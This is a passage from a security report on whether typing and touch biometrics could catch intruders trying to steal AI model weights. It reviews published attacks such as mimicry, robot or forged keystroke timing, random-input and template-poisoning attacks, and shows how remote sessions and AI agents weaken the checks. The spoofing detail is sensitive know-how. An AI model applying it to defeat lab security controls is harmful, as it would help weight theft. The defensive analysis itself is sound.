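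Copying model weights takes longer, so an alarm might still interrupt it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the copy gets the connection's full speed throughout. Copying them would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If an automatic response cut the connection after 3.3 minutes, the intruder would have about 250 gigabytes at 10 gigabits a second, 25 gigabytes at 1 gigabit a second and 2.5 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second. RAND advised assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the whole. On that assumption, 250 gigabytes could already be enough for a successful theft, while 25 gigabytes would probably be too little.

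These figures don't include the time an analyst would need to pick the real alarm out of the false ones. At 100 megabits a second, the lab would have more than two hours before a tenth of the file was copied out. At 10 gigabits a second, it would have 80 seconds, which is less than the average delay in the 200-person example, even without the analyst's time.

They also assume that the intruder keeps typing. Someone who enters one 40-character command and then leaves the keyboard alone provides 13 seconds of behaviour, even if the transfer takes hours. A limit on outgoing data would slow the theft, but it would give a behavioural system more behaviour to analyse only if the intruder kept using the keyboard or mouse.

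## How the measurements are spoofed

Nearly all the error rates and detection delays so far come from tests with zero-effort impostors, who behave normally and don't try to imitate the victim. Researchers like these tests because the participants can serve as one another's impostors, which keeps costs down. But someone who knows a system is checking their behaviour may try to behave differently. In a mimicry attack, a person imitates the victim's swipes or typing. Other attackers use generated input, meaning keystrokes, swipes or pointer movements produced by a machine.

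### Imitating someone's swipes

Frank and colleagues, who designed the *Touchalytics* system, argued that an onlooker could not learn features such as pressure and acceleration, because they are invisible. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel tested this claim in *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes* (2016). They recorded the swipes of 55 people, filmed nine of them, and recruited 32 attackers, some of whom were among the 55. Each attacker earned $10, plus up to $6 depending on how well they did.

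Each attacker had eight victims, which made 256 attacker-victim pairs. For four of the victims, the attacker watched videos about half a minute long, as often as they liked. For the other four, the attacker practised with an app that compared their swipes with recordings of the victim's and suggested corrections. The attackers then had to find information on a phone while swiping like the victim.

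The phone ran one of three systems. *Touchalytics* uses about 30 features of each swipe, and LXG uses only nine. SilentSense combines a few touch features with measurements of how the phone moves and turns in the hand. The systems based each decision on eight swipes, and the researchers set thresholds so strict that the systems would reject the phone's owner 20 per cent of the time.

| System | FAR for zero-effort impostors | Attacks that succeeded after watching | Attacks that succeeded after training |
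|---|---|---|---|
| *Touchalytics* | 0.4% | 75% | 81% |
| LXG | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| SilentSense | 0.2% | 92% | 91% |
| All three | – | 84% | 86% |

The success rates are not directly comparable with the false-accept rates (FARs), because attackers could try again after a rejection. About 73 per cent of the successful attackers who had watched videos needed only one attempt, so roughly 61 per cent of all attacks in that group worked first time. After training, about 73 per cent of all attacks worked first time. Both first-attempt rates are still far above the FARs.

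Frank and colleagues were right that acceleration is hard to copy, and the attackers also struggled with speed and curvature. But they copied pressure and swipe duration easily, and they did not need to get every feature right. They also needed little preparation, as nine in ten of those who succeeded after watching had watched for less than two minutes.

Khan and colleagues also made the task harder. Ten attackers who had to wait a week between the video and the attack, with only their own notes to help them, still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time against each system. Ten people who knew nothing about the features beat the three systems 50 to 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers replayed the recorded attacks against stricter thresholds, at which the systems would reject the owner 35 per cent of the time, the success rate fell only to 77 per cent after watching and 83 per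 cent after training.

However, the attackers had to pass only one decision, whereas a continuous system keeps checking. If an attacker had a 61 per cent chance of passing each eight-swipe decision independently, the system would catch them after an average of 8/(1 − 0.61), or about 21, swipes. Khan and colleagues expected attackers to last longer, because someone who has learned to swipe like the victim can go on doing so. Attackers who trained had to pass two consecutive decisions in practice before they could attack, but nobody in the experiment had to keep up the imitation for a whole session or while switching between swipe directions.

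The researchers concluded that touch is unsuitable as a security measure. Their results support this when the attacker has watched the victim and needs the phone only briefly.

### Imitating someone's typing

Typing should be harder to imitate, because differences of a few hundredths of a second matter. *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2018) describes an attack on a system that measures 24 features of each pair of keys typed on a phone's touchscreen. The attack was tested on three passwords of six or eight characters. When impostors made no effort to imitate the user's typing, the system wrongly accepted between 0.2 and 3 per cent of their attempts, depending on the password.

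The attackers knew the password and had a recording of the victim typing it. In the first experiment, ten attackers practised for up to ten minutes per password and then tried to reproduce the typing from memory. Only 6 per cent of attacks worked on the first attempt, and at most 70 per cent worked within three.

Many of these attackers had imitated the victim successfully while practising, but became less precise once the app stopped guiding them. In the attacks that failed, the gap between keystrokes differed from the gap in the last successful practice attempt by 24 milliseconds on average, compared with 15 milliseconds between the last two successful practice attempts.

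The researchers then gave 30 attackers guidance during the attack itself. Of 360 attacks, 73 per cent succeeded on the first attempt and 87 per cent within three, after about four minutes of practice on average. Faster typists succeeded more often, with rates of 93 to 96 per cent for the fastest ten and 82 to 86 per cent for the slowest ten.

For physical keyboards, the closest evidence is a 2013 study by Tey, Gupta and Gao, who trained 84 people to imitate two timing features of a victim's typing. Khan and colleagues report that the best 14 attackers got past the system 99 per cent of the time when they fully knew the victim's typing pattern. Those 14 were only a sixth of the group, so the result shows what a talented attacker can do but is weak evidence about a typical one.

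Both studies used short passwords that the attacker could rehearse. A continuous system checks whatever the person types, so an attacker would have to imitate the victim's rhythm across commands and sentences that the victim may never have typed. Khan and colleagues thought their method would also work on free text, partly because systems have to tolerate more variation in it, but they did not test this. A long session of free typing is probably harder to imitate by hand than a password, but it would be easier for a machine to imitate than for a person.

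### Robots and forged timings

A robot can repeat a gesture without tiring or losing accuracy. *Robotic Robbery on the Touch Screen* (Serwadda, Phoha and colleagues, 2016) describes two attacks in which a Lego robot swiped on a phone, one based on swiping patterns common in a large population and the other on samples stolen from the victim. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Hacking Gesture-Based Security* (2016), reports that the attacks raised the mean FAR across seven verification algorithms to as much as five times the zero-effort figure. At that rate, a system that normally accepts 5 per cent of impostor attempts would accept 25 per cent of the robot's.

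Imitating the average person works poorly against people whose behaviour is far from average. Serwadda and Phoha tried a similar robot in 2013 using only population data, and Khan and colleagues note that it failed against up to 40 per cent of victims because their swipes were too distinctive. A company could check in advance which of its staff have such unusual behaviour, but this would not show how vulnerable they are to an attacker who has recordings of them.

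Typing can be forged without a robot, because software or a device that poses as a keyboard can produce keystrokes with any timing. In another 2013 study, Serwadda and Phoha used typing data from more than 3,000 people to forge keystrokes. Later papers report the result differently. Khan and colleagues say the equal error rate (EER) rose from 28 to 84 per cent. Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Sensor-enhanced Keystroke Dynamics Against Statistical Attacks* (2016), say it rose by between 28.6 and 84.4 per cent in relative terms, which would turn an EER of 10 per cent into one of about 13 to 18 per cent. The 2016 account is more likely to be right, because it compares these figures with the paper's own results, which were calculated in the same way.

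Stanciu and colleagues ran a statistical attack on phone typing. Twenty students typed two passwords 20 times each. The attacker knew the password and had recordings of the other participants, but none of the victim. They assumed that the attacker could reproduce any input perfectly, and reported the most effective attack settings.

Researchers tried 16 ways of comparing new typing with the template, first with timing alone and then with readings from the phone's motion sensors, which pick up how the phone shakes and tilts as someone types.

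| Measurements | EER with zero-effort impostors | EER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 8.5–10.2% | 31–51% |
| Motion sensors only | 0.08–0.7% | 0.2–3.9% |
| Both | 0.08–0.9% | 0.2–14.9% |

An EER of 50 per cent is no better than chance, so the attack made some timing-only systems useless. The EER of the best system with motion sensors rose only from 0.09 to 0.22 per cent. Motion sensors provide many more features, and these vary more from person to person, so an attacker who guesses common values is much less likely to get enough of them right.

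Adding timing to the motion sensors made some systems more vulnerable to attack. Using both, one method had an EER of 0.46 per cent against zero-effort impostors but 14.9 per cent under attack. With motion sensors alone, no method's EER under attack exceeded 3.9 per cent. A measurement that improves results against zero-effort impostors can therefore make a system easier to spoof.

The result for motion sensors is encouraging, but it comes from 20 people in a controlled setting and covers only attackers with no data about the victim. It also does not apply to ordinary desktop keyboards, which have no motion sensors, so a system can measure only timing. Extra hardware could add other signals. The glove that Hyakuda and Jing tested, for example, measures finger pressure and hand movement, but they did not try to forge its readings.

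Forgery is far more effective when the attacker has recordings of the victim's typing. Stanciu and colleagues describe work by Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, who used a victim's recorded keystrokes to forge input and attack a continuous verification system. The equal error rate under attack ranged from 43.0 to 96.5 per cent. A rate above 50 per cent means that the forged typing tends to fit the victim's template better than the victim's own typing does. Stanciu and colleagues left this attack out of their experiment because they considered a computer that leaks its user's keystrokes to be already compromised beyond repair.

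### Random numbers that pass

An attacker who can send data straight to the biometric system may not need to imitate anyone. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) tested an attack that submits random numbers. The attacker knew how many features the system used and the range of each, but had no recordings of anyone and did not know which behaviour the system measured. The system replied only "accept" or "reject".

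Suppose, for example, that a system uses a single feature on a scale from 0 to 1. All the authorised person's values are below 0.5 and everyone else's are above it, so the classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. In a normal test, the FAR and the false-reject rate (FRR) are both zero. But an input chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has a 50 per cent chance of falling below the boundary and passing.

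Real systems use many features, and human behaviour covers only a tiny part of the possible combinations. Training penalises a classifier for errors on its examples, but there are no examples in the rest of the space. The classifier can therefore accept a large part of that space as the authorised person without affecting its measured error rates.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on swipes from 35 people who had used borrowed phones in everyday life. Each decision used one swipe, described by 27 features. The researchers submitted a million random inputs for each person, then retrained the classifiers with artificial noise added to the impostor examples, which made the classifiers reject the empty regions.

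| Classifier | FAR with real people | Random inputs accepted | FAR after retraining | Random inputs accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine, straight boundary | 32.5% | 49% | 34.0% | 1% |
| Support-vector machine, curved boundary | 26.5% | 41% | 26.5% | 3% |
| Random forest | 21% | 23% | 21% | 0% |
| Neural network | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |

Before retraining, an attacker facing the least resistant classifier needed about two attempts on average. Raising the threshold would have made little difference, except with the random forest. Some individuals were much more exposed than average. Their false acceptance rate (FAR) was about 20 per cent, but more than half of random inputs passed as theirs.

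The false acceptance rates (FARs) are high because each decision used a single swipe, and the researchers did not test a system that combines several. Combining swipes would lower the FAR for real people, but it might not stop an attacker who can resend an input that has already passed. To catch that attack, a system would have to look for exact repeats, which human movement almost never produces.

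The classifiers also accepted between 18 and 45 per cent of random screen readings, which the system itself converted into features. Retraining with noise in the features was not enough to prevent this, but adding examples of random strokes as well reduced acceptance to 1 per cent or less.

The defence takes little effort. It had little or no effect on the false acceptance rate (FAR) for three of the four classifiers, but raised it by five percentage points for the neural network. A lab should therefore treat high acceptance of random input as a fault to fix before using a system. However, the defence only helps the classifier reject inputs unlike any human behaviour, so it does not stop forgeries that resemble the victim.

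Systems that compare distances, as TypeNet does, may be less exposed. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a simple distance-based matcher accepted almost no random inputs, although it made more errors with ordinary ones. They did not test any typing system.

### Poisoning the template

If a system updates a template with every sample it accepts, an attacker can try to gradually move the template towards their own behaviour. After enough updates, the system would accept the attacker without further imitation.

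*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested such an attack on face recognition. The attacker had one picture of the victim and could present altered versions of their own face to the camera, but could not see or edit the stored template. The researchers simulated 1,000 attacker-victim pairs with photographs from a public dataset and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's unaltered pictures.

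More than 70 per cent of attacks succeeded with fewer than ten added samples when the attacker knew which neural network the system used, but about 15 per cent did when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a different network. The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed, so the victim would have had no reason to notice.

These percentages do not apply to typing or mouse movement, because faces and behaviour vary by different amounts and the attack relied on methods for altering images. The update process has the same weakness, however. Typing templates may need updating more often than face templates because people's rhythm changes with practice, which would give an attacker more opportunities.

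Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a detector for these attacks. It relies on the fact that poisoned samples all push the template towards the attacker, while ordinary variation in someone's appearance shifts it less consistently. It caught more than 99 per cent of attacks after two poisoned samples had been added. Its equal error rate was between 7 and 14 per cent, depending on what had changed in the genuine pictures, such as the person's pose or age.

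This defence might work less well for typing, because someone getting used to a new keyboard may also change steadily in one direction, and the detector could misclassify this as an attack. A simpler precaution is to update the template only after a separate identity check. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, which requires a PIN or password first. A lab could do the same by updating the template only with behaviour recorded soon after a staff member touches a hardware key, though this would not help if the authorised person immediately lets someone else take over.

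### Changing the correct answer

A recording of someone's swipes is less useful to an attacker if the victim's behaviour depends on something the attacker cannot see. *Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Moazzezi and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that randomly changes how far the screen's content moves in response to a swipe, between 80 and 120 per cent of the normal distance. People adapt by making slightly longer or shorter swipes, and the system checks whether the swipes fit both the person and the current setting.

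The researchers recorded 25 people using five settings in each direction. None reported anything abnormal when asked afterwards. To simulate an attacker with a robot, the researchers tested the victim's own recorded swipes against the system. They assumed the attacker had recordings from all five settings but did not know which was active.

With a single known setting, the EER under this attack was 50 per cent, because the system could not distinguish the victim's recorded swipes from new ones. Random settings lowered it to 32 per cent for horizontal swipes and 33 per cent for vertical ones, which is a real improvement but still leaves the system a weak barrier.

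Adding more settings would help only a little. With five, the attacker guesses correctly one time in five, and the EER is then 50 per cent. When the attacker guesses wrongly, the EER for horizontal swipes still averages about 27 per cent, because people swipe in much the same way under all the settings. The overall EER is therefore 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 27, or about 32 per cent. Even if the attacker never guessed correctly, it would stay at about 27 per cent unless the settings differed more, and users might then start to notice them.

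The hidden settings also reduced errors with ordinary impostors, to 4 per cent for horizontal swipes and 8 per cent for vertical ones. Both figures are probably too low, because Gong and colleagues drew their training and test swipes at random from the same recordings and trained on the people they later used as impostors. They did not use a physical robot, and they acknowledged that a robot with a camera might be able to work out the current setting.

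A similar system on a workstation could vary the pointer speed slightly, but this approach would not work for typing, which has no comparable setting to change.

### Detecting machine-made typing

Liveness detection tests whether input comes from a live person or a machine, regardless of who the person is. For typing, it looks for timing patterns that only machines produce. The simplest detectors flag typing that is too fast or too regular, so an attacker can evade them by slowing the input down and varying the gaps between keystrokes.

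*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) traces how generators of fake typing have since become more elaborate. Early programs drew each timing at random from a simple distribution. Monaco, Ali and Tappert (2015) proposed a model that also tries to reproduce how thinking affects typing rhythm. González, Calot and colleagues (2022) made each timing depend on the keys typed before it. They also built a liveness detector that runs after the identity check and catches forgeries whose timings are distributed too smoothly. In their tests, attackers who had timing data from the victim posed a greater threat.

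Lotto and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one generator would recognise the output of another. They used 12 generators to make artificial copies of 18,816 recorded typing sessions, with the same keys but different timings. Five simple generators drew timings at random or copied some basic patterns from human typing. Another five took account of the preceding keys and used timing statistics from the person they were imitating. The remaining two were neural networks trained to produce realistic typing. The detectors received only hold times and flight times, so they could not use the text.

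They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine sample a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When they trained and tested a random forest on the same generator, its AUC with 70 keystrokes was above 0.9 for every generator.

Results with unfamiliar generators were much less consistent. A detector trained on purely random timings recognised the output of other random-number programs almost perfectly, but often missed timings that followed human patterns. Detection depended on whether the training data included a generator that worked in a similar way. A defender may therefore need only one or two examples of each general method, rather than every program an attacker might use. Adding more methods did not always improve detection, because each then made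 up a smaller share of the training data.

More elaborate generators did not always evade detection better. Detectors trained on two of the generators that used the preceding keys also caught the neural networks' typing, with an AUC above 0.9. Detectors trained on the neural networks' output did not reliably catch simpler forgeries. After training on a mixture of four generators, the random forest performed worst against two of the simple programs, which reused timing patterns from real people. Its AUC was about 0.71 for both and at least 0.88 for the other ten generators.

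An AUC of 0.9 is too low for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 and a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human samples would catch only about 30 per cent of machine samples. With an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6 per cent. As with other behavioural scores, a lab would have to combine several decisions or accept many false alarms.

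Waiting for more keystrokes also gives the attacker more time. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 70 keystrokes and then levelled off, but a device typing a 40-character command would finish before the detector had recorded 70, even at human typing speed.

Lotto and colleagues ran all their tests offline, on files of keystroke timings. They never sent the forged keystrokes through a physical device and a working computer, which could add timing irregularities that make machine typing easier or harder to recognise. They also did not measure how often the detector would interrupt people during normal work. Their results suggest that liveness detection is worth including in a trial, but do not give an error rate that a lab could rely on.

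Such a detector would complement an identity check. On its own, the detector accepts anyone who types by hand, including an intruder at an unlocked machine, while an identity check alone may accept forged keystrokes that match the authorised person's template. When both are used, forged typing must look human and match the authorised person, though an attacker who replays long stretches of that person's real typing might still pass.

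### What a false-accept rate leaves out

A zero-effort FAR gives a minimum for a determined attacker's chances, because the attacker can always behave normally instead of imitating the victim. It gives no maximum, and no fixed factor converts it into a determined attacker's success rate. In the 2016 swipe experiment, SilentSense had the lowest zero-effort FAR of the three systems, but attackers who tried to fool it succeeded most often.

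Once some attackers try to evade the system, further reductions in the FAR soon stop mattering. Suppose that a fraction q of intruders are determined attackers who pass a decision with probability s, and that the rest make no special effort. The chance that a randomly chosen intruder passes is

(1 − q) × FAR + q × s

If one intruder in ten is determined and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, a system with a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.4 per cent lets 6.4 per cent of intruders through. Cutting the FAR to 0.04 per cent, which would take a very large test to confirm, only reduces this to 6.0 per cent.

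A lab could ask for a FAR measured under attack, but that figure would apply only to the attack tested. In Khan and colleagues' typing experiments, which used the same passwords and system throughout, the share of attacks that worked first time rose from 6 per cent without live guidance to 73 per cent with it.

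## Which assumptions about the input fail at an AI lab

Designers of a phone system can assume that the person holding the phone produces nearly all the input by touching the screen, that the phone itself measures this input, and that much of it consists of a few repeated gestures such as scrolling. These assumptions mostly fail for an engineer who works on model weights through a keyboard, a remote server and several AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf.

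### Touch input is plentiful

People do almost everything on a phone by touch, so even reading produces a steady supply of strokes. Lab staff mostly use a keyboard and a mouse or trackpad, which record different data from a touchscreen. The table lists some of the features that Frank and colleagues ranked, the share of uncertainty about the user that each one removed, and the closest measurement available from a mouse.

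| Touch feature | Uncertainty removed | Nearest mouse measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Contact area | 20.6% | None |
| Speed in the slower parts of the stroke | 19.6% | Pointer speed, which also depends on the computer's settings |
| Pressure | 17.3% | None |
| Overall direction | 11.1% | Direction of movement, which depends mostly on the target |
| Horizontal start and end points | about 10% each | Pointer position, which depends mostly on the last target and the next |
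| Stroke duration | 8.5% | Duration of movement |
| Time between strokes | 5.3% | Pause between movements |
| Phone orientation | 3.4% | None |

Some touchscreen features that have a counterpart on a mouse still lose much of their value. For example, the position of a swipe reveals a habit, but a user has to move the pointer to wherever the button is. Scrolling with an ordinary mouse wheel reveals even less, because the wheel reports only a series of steps, not how the finger moved.

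A trackpad is closer to a touchscreen, since it senses fingers on a surface. Most software receives only the resulting pointer movements and scrolls, but a company that manages its own computers might be able to collect the underlying contact readings. That would help only with staff who use the trackpad rather than a mouse.

Frank and colleagues noted that a mouse reports every movement of the pointer, while a touchscreen records nothing when the finger is in the air. This is one advantage of the mouse, but they also thought that touches might be less random because each one is deliberate. A mouse also lacks the pressure and contact area data that a touchscreen provides. It is harder to establish how much this reduces accuracy, because the swipe and mouse studies used different people and tasks.

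### The authorised person produces the input

Researchers studying swipe biometrics on phones could assume that the person holding the phone made the swipes. At an AI lab, agents do a growing share of the work under an engineer's name. An agent edits files and runs commands without pressing any keys, so a keystroke system has nothing to measure.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported in October, when Anthropic published the documents for its stock-market listing, that the company's AI model Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code. An amended filing, described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent, and daily code output per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. According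 to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude's share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025, and had passed 80 per cent by May 2026.

Agents also do much of the research. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Claude was leading 26 per cent of model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

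In June 2026, 98 per cent of OpenAI's employees were using its Codex agents, according to company data that Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT that month as in November 2025. More than a tenth of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

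These figures measure how much code the agents write, not how much people type. If total code output were 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of it, people would still be writing 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024. Their output would fall below the 2024 level only if Claude's share were above about 98 per cent. Better evidence that people type less comes from Anthropic's description of engineers as directing and reviewing code instead of typing it, and from one employee's remark that they had written no code for about five months, though neither includes a keystroke count.

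Engineers may be easier to recognise from what they still type, because instructions to an agent are ordinary prose, which is closer than code to the sentences in the keystroke datasets. Each hundred keystrokes might therefore be more informative, but the system would receive far fewer keystrokes.

Staff produced input without typing it long before agents arrived. Pasting takes two or three key presses, however long the text. A script, which is a file of stored commands, can do an afternoon's work after one typed line. Dictation software turns speech into text, so any timings reflect the software, not the speaker. A scheduled job may start while the person who wrote it is asleep, and locking that person's screen will not stop it.

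A behavioural system should treat all of this as missing evidence. If it scored dictated text as typing, it would probably reject the authorised person. If it counted a lack of input as a pass, an intruder could start a long job, stop typing and still pass.

Agents also let a person do more with each keystroke. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the work would normally have taken two to three days. An intruder at that keyboard could have given a harmful instruction in as few words.

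### How sparse typing delays a decision

Suppose a system needs 150 keystrokes for each decision. Kaluarachchi and colleagues used this sample size because it matches the usual length limit of a social-media message. The wait for each decision, in hours, is 150 divided by the number of keystrokes per hour. The first row of the table uses the average typing speed that Ayotte and colleagues cited, and the other rates are illustrative.

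| Keystrokes an hour | Wait for 50 keystrokes | Wait for 150 | Wait for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,220 (typing steadily) | 16 seconds | 48 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 (writing code by hand) | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 300 (directing agents) | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 60 (mostly reading) | 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The delay in catching an intruder depends on how fast the intruder types, not the engineer. An intruder who types steadily will produce 150 keystrokes in under a minute, even on the computer of an engineer who hardly types. But an intruder who works through the engineer's agents can type as little as the engineer does.

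Sparse typing also makes it harder to separate two people's input by starting a new window after every long pause. Suppose an engineer sends an agent an instruction of 100 keystrokes every 20 minutes. If the window restarts after each pause, it never reaches the 150 keystrokes needed for a decision. If it doesn't restart, a third of the window is still the engineer's typing when an intruder finishes a first instruction of the same length. A window of 50 keystrokes would avoid both problems but be less accurate.

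Enrolment also takes longer. Kaluarachchi and colleagues needed about 4,000 keystrokes to adapt a template, which would take more than 13 working hours at 300 keystrokes an hour.

Fewer decisions mean fewer false alarms. With a false-reject rate (FRR) of 1 per cent and 200 monitored staff, a system would raise 32 false alarms a day if it made two decisions an hour about each person, compared with 960 if it made one a minute.

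### Input is measured where it is made

A phone measures swipes on its own screen, but engineers often type on one computer to control another, such as a server in a data centre. They may use a remote desktop, which sends back a picture of the other computer's screen, or a terminal connection, which carries only text. A behavioural system on the server has no direct access to the keyboard, so it can record only the time each key press arrives.

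A constant delay does no harm. If someone presses two keys 140 milliseconds apart and each press takes 370 milliseconds to arrive, the presses still arrive 140 milliseconds apart. The problem is variation in the delay:

measured interval = true interval + (delay of second key − delay of first key)

If the delays vary independently with a standard deviation of 7 milliseconds, the error in the measured intervals has a standard deviation of √2 × 7, or about 10 milliseconds. For comparison, *KeyDrown* (2017) cites research in which skilled typists left 160 to 200 milliseconds between keystrokes.

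Kuzminykh, Ghita and Silonosov (2020), in *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern*, measured how much Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which does not send the time of each key press, distorts keystroke timing. They recorded 122 keystrokes from one person, about 15 seconds of typing, and replayed them 40 times under each of seven conditions. They then reduced the timings to 20 numbers and calculated the straight-line distance between the original typing and the version that reached the other computer. The average distance between two different people's typing was 8.5, and the last column shows each result as a share of that average.

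| Connection and other activity | Average delay | Distance from original | Share of distance between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second, no other traffic | under 1 ms | 1.07 | 13% |
| 1 megabit a second, heavy traffic | 10.5 ms | 1.07 | 13% |
| 1 megabit a second, slightly heavier traffic | 370 ms | 3.2 | 38% |
| 1 megabit a second, heavy traffic and a window moving quickly on the remote screen | 64 ms | 1.77 | 21% |
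| 100 megabits a second, file download | not given | 2.12 | 25% |
| 100 megabits a second, video on the remote screen | not given | 3.0 | 35% |

On the slow connection, other traffic made almost no difference until the line was about 90 per cent full. A small further increase in traffic tripled the distance, as the line began to lose data. The results for the file download and the video are more relevant to a lab, because they come from a much faster connection that lost no data. RDP gave key presses no priority, so they queued behind the file or the video. A log scrolling quickly across a remote screen might have a similar effect.

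Kuzminykh and colleagues concluded that keystroke timing over a remote desktop is better suited to a single check at login than to continuous authentication. Their measurements do not fully support this, because they replayed typing from only one person and did not calculate how many false accepts or false rejects the timing distortion would cause. Even the worst distortion was well under half the average distance between two people's typing, although some pairs of people type more alike than average.

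Terminal connections lose more information. Engineers commonly use SSH (secure shell), which gives them an encrypted command line on another computer. SSH sends characters but doesn't report when a key is released, so the server can calculate the intervals between key presses but not hold times or flight times. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) describes earlier research that reliably recovered these intervals from the timing of SSH traffic. Eavesdroppers could also use them to learn roughly one bit of information about a password, enough to halve the number of guesses they needed.

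OpenSSH, a widely used version of the software, now hides these timings. Since *release 9.5* (2023), the program on the user's computer has sent keystrokes at fixed intervals, every 20 milliseconds by default, and added fake ones after the typing stops. If someone presses two keys 142 milliseconds apart, at 99 and 241, the program might send them 160 apart, at 100 and 260. The rounding can change an interval by up to 20 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 8. A lab could turn the feature off, but anyone watching its network traffic could then see the rhythm of its staff's typing.

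Rounding alone may not matter much. *You Are as You Type* (Dehling, Koch and colleagues, 2024) replayed recorded typing into web browsers, which deliberately limit the precision of their clocks. The Tor browser rounds times to 16.667 milliseconds, so keys pressed every 100 milliseconds appeared to be about 83, 100 or 117 milliseconds apart. The two recognition methods tested were "surprisingly resilient" to such changes. With free text, less precise timing mainly increased the FRR, while the false-accept rate (FAR) rose only slowly. A lab would therefore mostly notice extra false alarms.

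*Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016) is less reassuring, because it cites earlier results that link coarser timing to higher equal error rates. It also estimates that timers in the recording computers limited the precision of two keystroke datasets to 15.6 and 46.4 milliseconds. Some published error rates therefore already include the effect of rounding about as coarse as OpenSSH's, but not of missing key releases or varying delays. A lab can avoid the missing releases and varying delays by measuring typing on the engineer's workstation, but it then has to trust what the workstation reports.

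### The device reports honestly

Researchers studying phones usually assume that an intruder is holding the device and using the touchscreen as any user would. Android also does not let one app read the touches made in another, so Frank and colleagues had to write their own app for reading text and viewing pictures.

An attacker who breaks into a lab workstation over the network may control the software that reports an engineer's typing. They could record the keystrokes and later replay their timings to make it look as if the engineer were still there.

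Measuring on the server does not solve this problem. Kuzminykh and colleagues favoured it partly because attackers might compromise the user's computer and enter the remote session midway. But the server receives only the key presses that the user's computer sends, and malicious software on that computer can send them with any timing.

Some attacks leave the reporting software untouched. Computers generally accept any USB device that identifies itself as a keyboard. Lotto and colleagues describe how the criminal group FIN7 mailed such devices to employees of transport, insurance and defence organisations. When plugged in, the devices typed commands that installed malicious software. A detector on the workstation might have caught this typing, because nobody had tampered with the detector yet. In their own tests, Lotto and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot disable or change the detector.

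When an attacker uses a stolen session token from another computer, commands reach the server while the engineer's keyboard is idle. A lab could look for this by comparing the server's command log with the record of the engineer's typing. But where AI agents work while engineers read or sleep, server activity without typing is normal. The comparison would work only if the lab could tell each agent's commands from the engineer's.

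Criminals have exploited the fact that computers accept whatever input a keyboard sends. We don't know how many would make the effort to forge an engineer's typing rhythm as well, but it probably depends on whether they know that the lab checks it.

### Tasks are uniform

Someone scrolling through a feed repeats one movement hundreds of times, with little at stake. Stroke rates differed by a factor of four even between the two simple tasks in the *Touchalytics* study.

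Work at a lab varies much more. Someone debugging reads for long stretches, then types a burst of short commands, many of them repeats. In a meeting, an engineer may type notes with a laptop on their knees or let a colleague take over the keyboard for a minute. During an incident, such as a failing training run or a suspected break-in, people may type in a hurry, in the middle of the night, on whatever computer is nearest.

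*Keystroke Biometrics*, by Tey, Gupta and colleagues, reports a study of 111 people that tested how everyday conditions affect typing checks. Conditions such as background music, exercise and playing a game raised the false rejection rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points with one classifier and 5.0 with another. The researchers also simulated users who were affected by such conditions half the time. Even with three attempts at each login, 30 per cent of these simulated users were locked out before their 50th login.

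If the same increases applied to the 200 staff, an FRR of 1 per cent would rise to between 4.6 and 6.0 per cent, and daily false alarms from 960 to roughly 4,400 to 5,700. But music and exercise are poor substitutes for a crisis, so a real incident could have a smaller or much larger effect.

An incident also affects many people at once. If 20 engineers start typing unusually within 15 minutes, their false alarms arrive together, when a lockout would do the most harm and the security team is busiest. The lab could make the system more lenient during an incident, but an intruder could then wait for one or cause one. Separate templates for different kinds of work might help with debugging, which engineers do all the time, but few people deal with enough emergencies to provide a template for them.

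### What carries over from phones

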